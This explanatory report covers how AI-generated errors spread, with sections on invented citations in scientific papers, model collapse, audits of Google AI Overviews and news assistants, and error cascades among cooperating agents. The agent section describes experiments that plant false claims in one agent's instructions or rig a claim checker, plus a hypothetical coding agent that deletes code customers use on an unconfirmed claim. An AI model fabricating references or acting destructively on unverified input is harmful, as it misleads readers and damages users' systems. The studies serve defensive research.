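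Grokipedia is a clearer case because its articles are known to come from an AI model, xAI's Grok. xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025. In January 2026 the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. One answer repeated claims about the British historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, which fewer other pages cover, but not on some subjects where the encyclopedia's errors were well known.

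Suppose Grok invents a detail about a minor historian and Grokipedia publishes it. If ChatGPT repeats the detail from that page, a user who checks the answer with Grok will find that the two agree, even though they come from rival companies that share no model weights. Comparing models by developer, or by the similarity of their mistakes in tests without search, would miss this kind of dependence.

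### Invented references

Scientific papers offer the best measurements of how much material fabricated by AI reaches the permanent record, because researchers can check whether a cited work exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles.

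The researchers searched for each cited title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of references. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They found some of the rest on Google Scholar. Many of the remaining references were real works with misspelled titles or in journals that the databases didn't cover. Such failed matches had been about equally common every year until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the researchers counted only the increase since then as invented references.

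| Archive | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, these archives received 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, for which the researchers checked a random 10% of papers and scaled up the result. The method can't identify which individual references are fake. It also assumes that only AI caused unmatched references to rise, which seems reasonable, since papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

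The invented references are spread across many papers, not confined to those of a few careless authors. On arXiv, the average paper in the sample had about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% amounts to one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. In most affected papers, only a small proportion of the references were invented. In one extreme case, an audit described in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) flagged 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary surgery. Some of the references the audit found combined an invented title with an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper, so a reader who only checks that the link works could mistake them for real ones.

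Human checks catch only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that these were 4.5 times as common in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators as in accepted papers. An estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through, though moderators aren't supposed to audit reference lists. Peer review also missed most of them. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

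Invented references often name prolific researchers. When Zhao and colleagues could link the authors named in invented references to real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. A famous name makes a nonexistent paper more believable, and it may also earn the scientist credit for work that nobody did.

The researchers counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself. This is sensible for old books and obscure reports. But if a popular model gives the same invented title to a dozen authors and they cite it, Google Scholar will show several citations and the check will count the title as real. The study's estimate is therefore most likely to miss the invented titles that have spread furthest. Such repeats may be rare, but one would expect to find them among products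 that share a model.

### Training on the results

Text that goes back onto the web can also end up in the training data of later models. In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when this repeats over generations. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Later models increasingly produced the text that earlier models were likely to produce, and added strange errors of their own. One passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation. Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse.

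When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose a training set has 100 documents about an illness, and one of them mentions a rare side effect. A model that learns these proportions perfectly will mention the side effect in 1% of the documents it writes. If it writes 100 documents for the next model to learn from, the chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each model learns only from the one before, a side effect lost this way never returns. The chance that it has vanished is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

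The loss in this example comes entirely from repeatedly taking small samples, so it would happen even if the models made no mistakes. Imperfect models also add errors, which the next generation learns as facts. The facts most at risk are rare ones, about which models are also most likely to fabricate answers.

The example assumes that each developer throws away the original documents, which would be odd. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares this with a more natural arrangement, in which developers add new synthetic text to the old data and delete nothing. The original mention of the side effect then stays in the pool. There is only about a 6% chance that nine generations of models would all fail to mention it, and even then it would still be in one document out of 1,000.

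Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. When each generation's data replace the last, the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, after n generations it is the first generation's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times its original size with replacement but only 1.55 times with accumulation. In experiments with small language models and image models, performance similarly worsened with replacement but stayed roughly stable with accumulation.

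The reply is convincing about the total collapse of models. Developers keep old data and filter what they add, and the best models have become more accurate while the web has filled with AI text. But the proof assumes that the original data are sound and that each generation adds a similar amount. If AI text grows much faster than human writing, a rare fact could still become a tiny share of the training data, and a model may learn it poorly even though it hasn't vanished.

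An archive that keeps everything also keeps false claims. A web archive from 2024 may still hold the posts about bixonimania and both fake papers, without the withdrawal notices that came two years later. A developer who trains on it would have to know about the hoax to remove the posts and papers, or else rely on newer pages that explain the hoax.

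## What a citation does and does not guarantee

AI products cite web pages so readers can trace an answer to its source, but a cited answer can still be false. The page may not contain the statement, the page may be wrong, or the answer may combine details from several accurate pages into a claim that none of them supports. Google's AI Overviews have produced errors of all three kinds.

### Three failed answers

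In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues recorded an Overview that described Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight that April, as a mission that orbits the Moon. According to one of the pages it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit, so anyone who opened that page could have found the mistake.

In May 2024, shortly after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, one Overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, advice that came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. Another suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an old joke from Reddit. The sources did contain this advice, just as the fake papers did describe bixonimania, so checking the answers against their sources would have revealed no mismatch. Google (2024) responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and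 on user-generated content that could mislead people. According to 9to5Google, the company said Overviews were about as accurate as Featured Snippets but shared no data.

The third kind of error is harder to see. An Overview gave around 10:30 p.m. on March 15 as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. The cited pages had the right date, but the only one that mentioned 10:30 p.m. was about the 2025 ceremony. Another page gave the usual length as three and a half hours. The answer was a reasonable estimate, but none of the pages gave a scheduled end time for 2026.

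The automated checker that Xu and colleagues used classified the Oscars claim as supported, though only vaguely. Such checkers are better at detecting statements that are missing from their sources than statements that combine their sources incorrectly, and they don't test whether the sources are right.

### What the links support

The Oscars answer was one of the 7,583 Overviews Xu and colleagues got from their 55,393 trending queries. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning extracted 98,020 separate factual claims from the Overviews and compared each with the text of every page its Overview cited.

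| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Absent from the sources | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| Contradicted by a source | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film |

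The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues classed as unsupported. Some of these claims are probably true. No cited page mentioned AXS, but the company that owns AXS also owns Coachella's promoter. *Good Grief* opened in a few cinemas in December 2023 and on Netflix the following month, so the two pages that gave different years could both be right.

The failures were unevenly spread. Every claim was supported in 41.9% of the Overviews, while fewer than half the claims were supported in 2.7%. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, an Overview with 13 claims, about the average number, would be fully supported only 22% of the time. Some of the difference comes from short Overviews, which have fewer chances to fail, but a reader is still more likely to see a few bad answers than a small flaw in every answer.

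Weather forecasts account for some of the apparent failures. In the Climate category, where many searches were for forecasts, only 48.2% of claims had support. Google takes current temperatures and wind speeds from a live data feed, and the weather sites it cites update their pages constantly. The researchers' crawler often saved those pages hours or days after the Overview appeared. By then the numbers had changed, so the checker marked accurate figures as contradicted or absent. Searches about school closures had the same problem. Still, leaving out all 128 Climate Overviews would lower the overall rate only from 11.0% to about 10.3%, assuming 13 claims in each.

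Missing social media pages are a larger source of uncertainty. The crawler did not collect pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which supplied 14% of the citations. Of the 9,449 claims that were absent or contradicted, 5,658 came from Overviews that cited at least one of these pages. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, especially for claims that another cited page contradicted.

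Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources cited in Overviews was largely independent of how well they supported the claims. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, built from expert and public ratings of news sites, the sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73 and those in the ordinary first-page results 0.61, though a different measure, based on links between news sites, showed no significant gap. A model can add an invented detail when summarizing a Reuters report as easily as when summarizing a blog post. If Google cited only reputable sites, it would probably avoid more satire and fake research, but it would not do much about claims that appear on none of the cited pages.

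The citations also change quickly. Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for queries that trended on more than one day. Only 0.24% of consecutive pairs cited exactly the same pages, and the average Jaccard similarity was 0.157. With eight links in each Overview, a pair would share about two. Many of these queries were about developing news, so some change is natural. Someone who wants to show that an Overview misreported its sources needs to save copies of the Overview and the sources at the time.

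### Health questions

Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support in their audit of health answers. They took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and received 3,481 Overviews. They divided these into 24,060 statements, counting each paragraph or bullet point as one. About half (50.6%) had a citation that the researchers could check. Another 20.8% were factual but had no citation. The rest were headings or conversational text, or cited pages that the researchers could not fully retrieve.

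HallOumi, an open-source program that estimates whether a text supports a statement, found support for 47.1% of the checkable statements. The researchers knew that it was too strict, because people had also judged a sample of 100. The human coders found support for 67 of these statements, and HallOumi agreed on 51 of the 67, a sensitivity of 76.1%. Of the 33 that the coders considered unsupported, it agreed on 30, a specificity of 90.9%. A standard formula from medical screening uses these two rates to correct the total:

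corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction is based on only 100 statements. Only one coder judged each statement, so nobody knows how often two coders would have agreed.

About 40% of the factual statements in these Overviews had a citation that supported them. The 56.7% figure is higher because it leaves out statements with no citation.

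Of the Overviews for low-risk questions, 6.4% had no citations, compared with 8.1% for medium-risk questions and 17.6% for high-risk ones. The high-risk group included possible emergencies, where a poor answer could delay urgent care. Agnoli and colleagues assigned the risk levels by grouping HealthBench's themes. Question length seems to explain part of the pattern, since the questions that produced no citations were much longer on average. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the shares without citations were 4.3% for low risk, 6.5% for medium and 7.5% for high.

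### Two support rates that cannot be compared

The two teams measured different things, so their figures of 89% for claims in general and 57% for health claims do not show that Google's links support health claims less often. In Xu and colleagues' own data, health had the highest support of any category, at 94.8%, although it included only 74 Overviews.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
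|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, half of them about sports | Long, detailed health questions |
| Unit | One factual claim | One paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that count as support | Any page cited in the Overview | Only the pages cited for that statement |
| Advice to the reader | Left out | Included |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, with a correction |
| Support found | 89.0% | 56.7% |

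If an Overview attaches the right page to the wrong paragraph, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, because they searched all the cited pages, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. The choice of unit can also make Agnoli and colleagues' method the more lenient one. They counted a statement as supported if at least half of its factual sentences were supported, so a bullet point with one supported and one unsupported sentence counts as a success. Xu and colleagues would record one success and one failure.

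Xu and colleagues instructed their model to keep only statements of fact and to leave out advice, instructions and recommendations. This omission may matter even more, because advice is often the part of a health answer that people act on. Their method would probably have skipped the unsupported advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head.

The checkers also err in opposite directions. In 16 of the 19 cases where HallOumi's verdict differed from the human coders', HallOumi had missed support that the coders could see. Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind. The reviewers agreed with 98, including all 60 verdicts that a claim was unsupported, and the other two verdicts were too lenient.

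That is a good result, but it rests on only 20 verdicts of each kind. One of the two mistakes was a verdict of clear support and the other a verdict of vague support, so the error rate in each group was 5%. If 5% of all favourable verdicts were given to unsupported claims, the total share of unsupported claims would be about 15%, not 11%. The share may be lower than that, since the right label for the "clear" claim could have been "vague". In a sample of 100 Overviews, Grok also missed about one fact in six. It extracted 1,379 claims but left out 273 facts, and nobody checked whether the sources supported those.

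A fair comparison would require applying both methods to the same set of Overviews. Until someone does that, each study is better evidence about its own question than about whether health differs from other subjects.

### Whether support makes answers more accurate

A linked source can support a statement that is wrong, so Agnoli and colleagues also graded the health answers against the physicians' criteria. Each criterion awards points for something a good answer should contain or deducts them for something it should avoid. On average, the Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and errors for 11%. The completeness score was low partly because the physicians wrote their criteria for longer chatbot answers.

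For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. At least one such claim appeared in 22.2% of the Overviews for these questions. This figure doesn't apply to health searches in general, because the physicians presumably wrote these warnings where they expected mistakes. A general test for factual errors can miss such claims, as 28% of the Overviews that passed one still contained a claim the physicians had warned against. The Overviews did better in possible emergencies, where 94.9% referred people to care with the right urgency.

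OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading. In a test on 3,000 examples, it agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. But those examples used HealthBench's general criteria, which apply to many questions. The criteria for the harmful claims were written for individual questions, so the test is weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 graded those claims correctly.

Overviews that were better supported by their citations did not score higher for accuracy and completeness. The correlation between support and the combined score was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship, and it was only slightly higher among the short questions (0.06). Overviews with no citations did about as well as the others (40.4% against 39.2%). Mistakes by the two automated graders would make any real relationship look weaker, but a strong one would probably still have been visible.

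Agnoli and colleagues suggest three explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus. Gemini may write mostly from its weights and make little use of the pages. Or it may write the answer first and then look for links that match.

If either of the last two explanations is right, citations could hide the effects of a shared model. Suppose Gemini has learned a false dosage. An Overview might give that dosage with links to a hospital and a newspaper, and the Gemini app might link to two other sites for it. A reader would see two answers with four sources, although both answers came from the same model. Comparing Gemini's answers with search switched on and off would help test this, but Agnoli and colleagues did not include that comparison.

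### Google's account of the process

Google has since described how it selects and checks links. In November 2026 it published a document for website owners, Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the main steps:

1. Google's systems check that the ranked search results are relevant to the query, and give the model snippets from those pages.
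2. The model may run related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out", to cover other parts of the question.
3. The model writes a response based on the results, and then cites and links to the pages that support it. Google calls this last part "corroboration".
4. Other systems choose which links to display, and how, by weighing relevance, quality, a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

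The order of the third step fits the suggestion that links come after the answer, although Google says the model works from search results from the beginning. Using snippets could also cause errors. A snippet might include a recommended dose but leave out a warning, three paragraphs later, that pregnant women should not take the drug. The answer would then match the page's wording but still give bad advice.

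Because the last step takes layout and variety into account, the visible links may not include every page the model used. Some claims that the auditors marked as unsupported could have come from a page that Google's systems left out. Those claims would be less invented than they appeared, but readers would have no better way to check them.

The second step helps explain a result that puzzled Xu and colleagues. Google describes Overviews as closely tied to its ranking systems, yet 29.8% of the sites Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. The researchers concluded that Overviews must select sources differently. Related searches would produce much the same pattern, since each has its own first page. The sites missing from the original first page were, if anything, slightly more credible than the others.

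Google's document also covers accuracy checks before a response appears, ongoing evaluation, and what publishers can do when an Overview misattributes their content. Both audits looked at finished Overviews, so the failures they counted had got past whatever checks Google was running. Xu and colleagues want Google to publish accuracy targets for each subject and give independent researchers the data to test them. Their own 40-day sample took considerable engineering to collect.

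In 2025 Google described AI Overviews as a feature for searches where it had "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google also warns users, on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that Overviews "can and will make mistakes". Both descriptions can be true, because a product that is right most of the time can still make many mistakes across billions of users.

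### Short questions with known answers

A simpler way to test accuracy is to ask questions that have one short answer. In April 2026 the New York Times published an analysis by Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the analysis covered 4,326 Google searches based on SimpleQA, a factual test from OpenAI. Google's AI Overviews were right 85% of the time when they ran on Gemini 2 and 91% of the time on Gemini 3, so the number of wrong answers fell from about 650 to about 390.

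Google objected that SimpleQA is full of errors, that its questions don't resemble real searches, and that one AI model had graded another. The first objection has some basis. When OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, it estimated that about 3% of the questions had faults such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. If Overviews was marked wrong on all of these, faulty questions would account for a third of its errors on Gemini 3. The second objection is fair too, because OpenAI deliberately collected questions that its own models found difficult. But neither objection explains why the score rose by six points on the same questions, so the improvement is more convincing than either percentage alone. Google has since moved its hardest searches to Gemini 4.

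Agnoli and colleagues note that Oumi's evaluation also found that the cited sources supported only 67% of what it checked. If that figure and the 91% accuracy figure describe the same answers, at least 24% of the answers were correct but not supported by their links. The model may have learned these answers in training, or Google may have attached the wrong pages. A reader who checks the links can't tell these correct answers from fabricated ones.

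### News answers

AI assistants have had similar trouble with news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to judge about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

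These results are from mid-2025, and all four products have changed their models since. The journalists worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their reporting, and they counted faults, such as missing context, that wouldn't make an answer false. But they knew the subjects well and could recognise an error in a source or in how an answer combined sources, which a program like HallOumi is not designed to do.

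One test question was who the pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in some of their answers, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him in May. As with bixonimania, a shared model could explain why Copilot agreed with ChatGPT, but not why Gemini did. All three most likely named Francis because they had learned from text written while he was alive. A person who checked one assistant against the others could therefore have received the same outdated answer three times, but a current news page would have given the correct one.

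### How often people open the sources

Citations can expose an error only if somebody reads them. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), of the Pew Research Center, studied the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, users clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

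At that rate, if a thousand people saw an Overview with a false claim, about ten would open one of its sources. They might not open the one relevant to the claim, since Overviews cite eight pages on average. People also click for reasons other than checking, such as to buy tickets or read the rest of a story. But many searches need no checking, and a user who doubts an answer may type a new query instead of following a link.

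The comparison between 8% and 15% is imperfect because Google tends to show summaries for some kinds of search more than others, and people who ask a simple question might have clicked less anyway. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen (2026), cited by Xu and colleagues, avoided this problem with a randomised field experiment. Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, while users reported no greater satisfaction. The summaries themselves evidently discourage people from visiting the pages behind them.

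This could eventually affect the sources too. At least half of the pages cited in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected carried advertising, and their publishers earn less when fewer people visit. If some publishers stop producing original reporting, there will be fewer reliable pages to outrank a false one, particularly on obscure subjects. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it.

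A citation can make people trust an answer even if they never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with relevant citations, random citations or none. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

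## How agents build on a false answer

Many companies now divide a job among several agents, each with its own instructions, and software passes text from one agent to the next. If one agent invents a fact, the others may build on it. People seldom open the sources behind an answer, and an agent that receives another agent's answer may have no sources to open. An error cascade occurs when successive agents adopt the same false claim from earlier output. This can happen even when the agents use different models, because the claim is in the text they receive.

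### How a guess becomes an instruction

Suppose a company wants to update its payment software. A research agent reads some forum posts and writes that the supplier probably retired its old interface in March, though it could not confirm this. A second agent condenses ten such notes into one page and writes that the supplier retired the old interface in March. A planning agent turns the page into a list of tasks, including one to remove the old interface. The coding agent receives only that task and deletes code that customers still use.

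Each step looks reasonable by itself. A summary has to leave something out, and qualifications are easy to cut. Agents also often exchange data in fixed fields, and if a form has a field for the retirement date but none for confidence, the doubt is lost. Once the claim has been turned into a task, it is no longer a statement that can be qualified. If a qualification has an 80% chance of surviving each of four handovers, it has only a 41% chance of surviving all four (0.8⁴).

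The origin of the claim can be lost in the same way. Unless the software labels the source of each piece of text, the coding agent can't tell the supplier's documentation from a forum post or another model's guess. Several agents may then repeat the claim, and an agent that reads their messages finds what looks like agreement. The parent whose child bumped their head had the same problem with three matching answers, but here it happens inside a single product, where nobody sees the answers.

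### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim among agents much as epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease. An agent has adopted the claim if its output either states the claim or depends on it. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. In the next round, this becomes

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · f_i(t)

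f_i(t) = 1 − Π_j (1 − β · s_j(t))

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The spread rate β is the chance that a message containing the claim leads a reader to adopt it. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for example after checking it. f_i is the probability that at least one incoming message leads agent i to adopt the claim.

While few agents hold the claim, their expected number is multiplied by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. A is a table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, measures how strongly the agents influence one another. The claim spreads at first if βρ(A) is greater than δ.

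Take five agents that all read one another. Each one's output goes to four others, so ρ(A) is 4. For this arrangement, Xie and colleagues estimated a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025 from their experiments. βρ(A) is then 1.48, about 59 times δ. If one agent starts with the claim, it still has it in the next round with a probability of 97.5%, and each of the other four adopts it with a probability of 37%. The expected number of agents with the claim is therefore 0.975 + 4 × 0.37, or about 2.5. Repeating the full calculation gives these figures:

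| Round | Expected number of agents with the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.8 |

The simple growth factor is useful only at the very beginning, because by round 2 it predicts that six agents will have the claim when there are only five. In the experiment, an average of 98% of the agents had the claim after five rounds.

### A chain that should have been safe

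The growth criterion fails for one of the most common arrangements, a one-way chain in which each agent writes only to the next. A chain has no loops, so ρ(A), which measures feedback, is 0. βρ(A) is then also 0, which is below any positive recovery rate δ, so the criterion predicts that a false claim will fade. But in the chain that Xie and colleagues tested, where the fitted β was 0.92 and δ was 0.005, the false claim reached 92% of the agents.

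The prediction is correct in the very long run, because the first agent in the model eventually drops the claim, no other agent passes it back, and the later agents then drop it too. But with a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent keeps the claim for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted five. In that time, the claim has a 72% chance of reaching the fifth agent without a failed handover (0.92⁴), and the agents nearer the start are almost certain to get it. An office workflow in which agents draft, edit and approve a document is a chain of this kind, and it ends long before the claim would disappear.

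Xie and colleagues don't discuss the chain's ρ(A) of 0. They call the criterion a "theoretical heuristic" and caution that it is not a calibrated predictor of risk. They also warn that the ratio βρ(A)/δ is unreliable when δ is close to zero, and recommend comparing βρ(A) with δ directly. For a chain, this comparison also gives the wrong answer. In another arrangement, they added reverse links to the chain, each with a 30% chance. A single reverse link would raise ρ(A) from 0 to 1, which implies greater danger under the criterion, but the claim spread to fewer agents (82%).

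The criterion can also raise a false alarm. When the researchers protected a team of agents with the fastest version of their defence, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and the fitted δ was 0. With δ at 0, the criterion predicts growth for any positive β, so it still predicted growth here, although the claim's final share had dropped from 80% to 18%. For short jobs, the spread rate and the number of handovers are probably better guides to the danger than ρ(A).

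### What the agents were copying

The fitted rates come from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random string of characters. They counted another agent as having adopted the string if that agent's output contained the exact string, and they ran 20 trials for each arrangement. β therefore measures how readily agents repeat text, not how readily they accept a false statement. A recovery rate near zero is also unsurprising, because a random string contains no error for an agent to correct.

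A second experiment used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the standing instructions of one agent in each of six teams built with popular frameworks such as LangGraph and AutoGen. In five teams every agent ended up using the notice, and in the sixth an average of 89% did, even though the teams included reviewers. The test was demanding, though, because developers train models to follow their standing instructions rather than question them.

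False claims made as plain statements in ordinary messages rarely reached the finished work, with one exception in which they did so in 47% of runs. Claims that the researchers deliberately presented as authoritative got through in most runs. Fabrications that models produce on their own can resemble either kind. A bare wrong date looks like a plain statement, while the invented quotation that gpt-oss 120B attributed to an Intel manual looks more like a claim presented as authoritative.

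How far a claim spread also depended on where it started. In a star-shaped team, a coordinator exchanges messages with several workers, who don't read one another's output. A claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent in both star-shaped teams tested. A claim that started with a worker had an average infection rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, another framework. A company that can check only one agent should probably check the coordinator.

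Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. When somebody intervened at step 2, the team had accumulated an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. An increase is nearly guaranteed, because more work has happened by step 6. These averages measure how much work there is to clean up, but not whether the agents resist the correction.

### A record of every claim

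Xie and colleagues propose a defence that sits between the agents and keeps a history of their claims. It breaks each message into statements and compares them with those it has already confirmed. It passes on statements that follow from the confirmed ones, and returns statements that contradict them to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. The rest are uncertain, and the system's setting determines what happens to them. The fastest setting passes them on with a warning label, the balanced one checks only those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strict one checks them all.

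The researchers compared these settings with a simpler remedy, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it:

| Defence | Runs whose final result was free of the claim | Runs with a usable result free of the claim | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Record, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Record, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
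| Record, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Xie and colleagues report that the defence prevented final spread in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is the average for the fastest setting. In the worst combination of team, setting and type of claim, the defence prevented final spread in 58% of runs. The strict setting used nearly three times as many tokens as the fastest one for a gain of five percentage points, so a company would need a good reason to choose it.

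The system has to block a suspect claim as well as detect it, because a warning in a log doesn't change the text that the next agent reads. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking, only 3% of the final results were free of the claim, about the same as with no defence (2%).

The record's usefulness depends on which claims are entered as confirmed. In the experiment, the researchers checked uncertain claims with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and a knowledge base they had built. A real company's knowledge base may have nothing on an obscure subject, just as there was no reliable page about bixonimania. A mistake in the confirmed record could also be worse than no record, because the system would approve later statements that repeated the mistake and send corrections back as contradictions.

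### Chains in which errors shrink

Errors that models make on their own can behave differently. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Half of the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

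In the three-agent chains, the average fabrication score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The two-agent chains changed less, with the score falling from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790. On this evidence, passing an answer along a chain removes more fabrication than it adds but slightly lowers accuracy.

It may seem odd that fabrication and accuracy could fall together. The explanation probably lies in the score, which is not the share of claims that are false. It combines a language model's judgement with a formula that gives each claim the value

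r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ)

Here s is the claim's similarity to the closest fact on a reference list, ψ is its resemblance to known patterns of fabrication, and λ is the weight given to those patterns. ψ is always above zero. If λ is 1 and ψ is 0.5, even a claim that matches a reference fact perfectly scores 0.25, and a true claim that is missing from the list scores higher. A later agent can therefore improve the score by cutting unusual details, even true ones, or by writing more like the reference list.

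Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. They classified 35% of the cases as corrections, 19% as errors that became weaker, 21% as errors that stayed the same, and 7% as errors that grew. Another 11% were deletions, and in 4% an agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim.

The order of the models is a bigger complication. The published averages are consistent only if GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. For instance, LLaMA's average score across the experiment matches the final score of the three-agent chains to six decimal places. The last answer might therefore have scored better because two agents had already worked on it, or because LLaMA wrote it.

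Jamshidi and colleagues also tested all six possible orders, which helps separate the two explanations. The final scores were 0.263 and 0.271 when LLaMA came last, and 0.326 and 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did. The GPT-5.3 scores are still well below the roughly 0.42 it got when it wrote first, so the chain seems to reduce the score, but a large part of the reported improvement comes from the choice of the last model. That choice may also explain much of the lost accuracy, because with GPT-5.3 last, accuracy was 0.789 and 0.791, almost exactly what it was at the start of the main experiment.

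A single model that wrote from retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, at about 0.80 to 0.82 compared with 0.77, but its fabrication score was higher.

### The same agents with and without planted claims

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), a companion paper by the same lead author, allows a more direct comparison. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read one another's answers between rounds. Two agents ran on GPT-5.3, two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two on Qwen3.8-Max. The error rate in this experiment is the share of individual claims that were wrong and unsupported.

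| Condition | Error rate in round 1 | Error rate in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted claims | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| One agent plants false claims | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Two agents plant matching false claims | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| The program that checks claims favours false ones | 8.9% | 16.4% |

The error rate rose in every round of discussion when claims were planted. Without planted claims, the agents made few errors, and discussion neither removed nor spread them. The direction of the effect is much more consistent than its size, which deserves some caution because the paper's tables contradict one another. Elsewhere in the paper, the error rate without planted claims is 1.8%, and one table lists an average cascade size of 7.6 in what is apparently a system of six agents.

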